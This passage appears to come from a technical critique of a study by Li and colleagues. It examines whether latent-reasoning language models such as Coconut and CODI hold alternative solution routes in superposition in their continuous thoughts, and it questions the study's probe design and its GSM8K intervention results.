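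A simpler explanation for a high probe score is that the probe found no information about the answer, since it would then also give each side about 0.5. The paper describes the probe in one place as a fixed prompt and in another as a classifier trained to predict how each run ended. Coconut and CODI normally compute their thoughts without random choices, so runs on the same question would have identical thoughts and differ only in the sampled answer. If the probe was a classifier, it could not tell such runs apart, and its uncertainty would look like superposition. Even a real balance between "yes" and "no" could reflect the model's uncertainty rather than superposition.

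Li and colleagues also measured how changing one thought affected what they could read out from later ones. On GSM8K, the effects often skipped neighbouring thoughts, whereas in written reasoning they mostly reached the next step. A single calculation could produce the same skips, so they need not mean that several paths run in parallel. In Carmen's problem, for example, the model needs the 30 minutes of crosswords for the final sum but not for the sudokus in between.

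For short arithmetic problems, the evidence suggests that the model does one calculation and stores its intermediate results in different thoughts. The model can merge steps, produce a result early or leave part of the work until the answer, so the thoughts don't always match the steps of a written solution. The experiments provide no good evidence that a single thought holds two alternative solution routes, but they were poorly suited to finding any. Most checked one solution at a time, and many of the problems had only one natural route.
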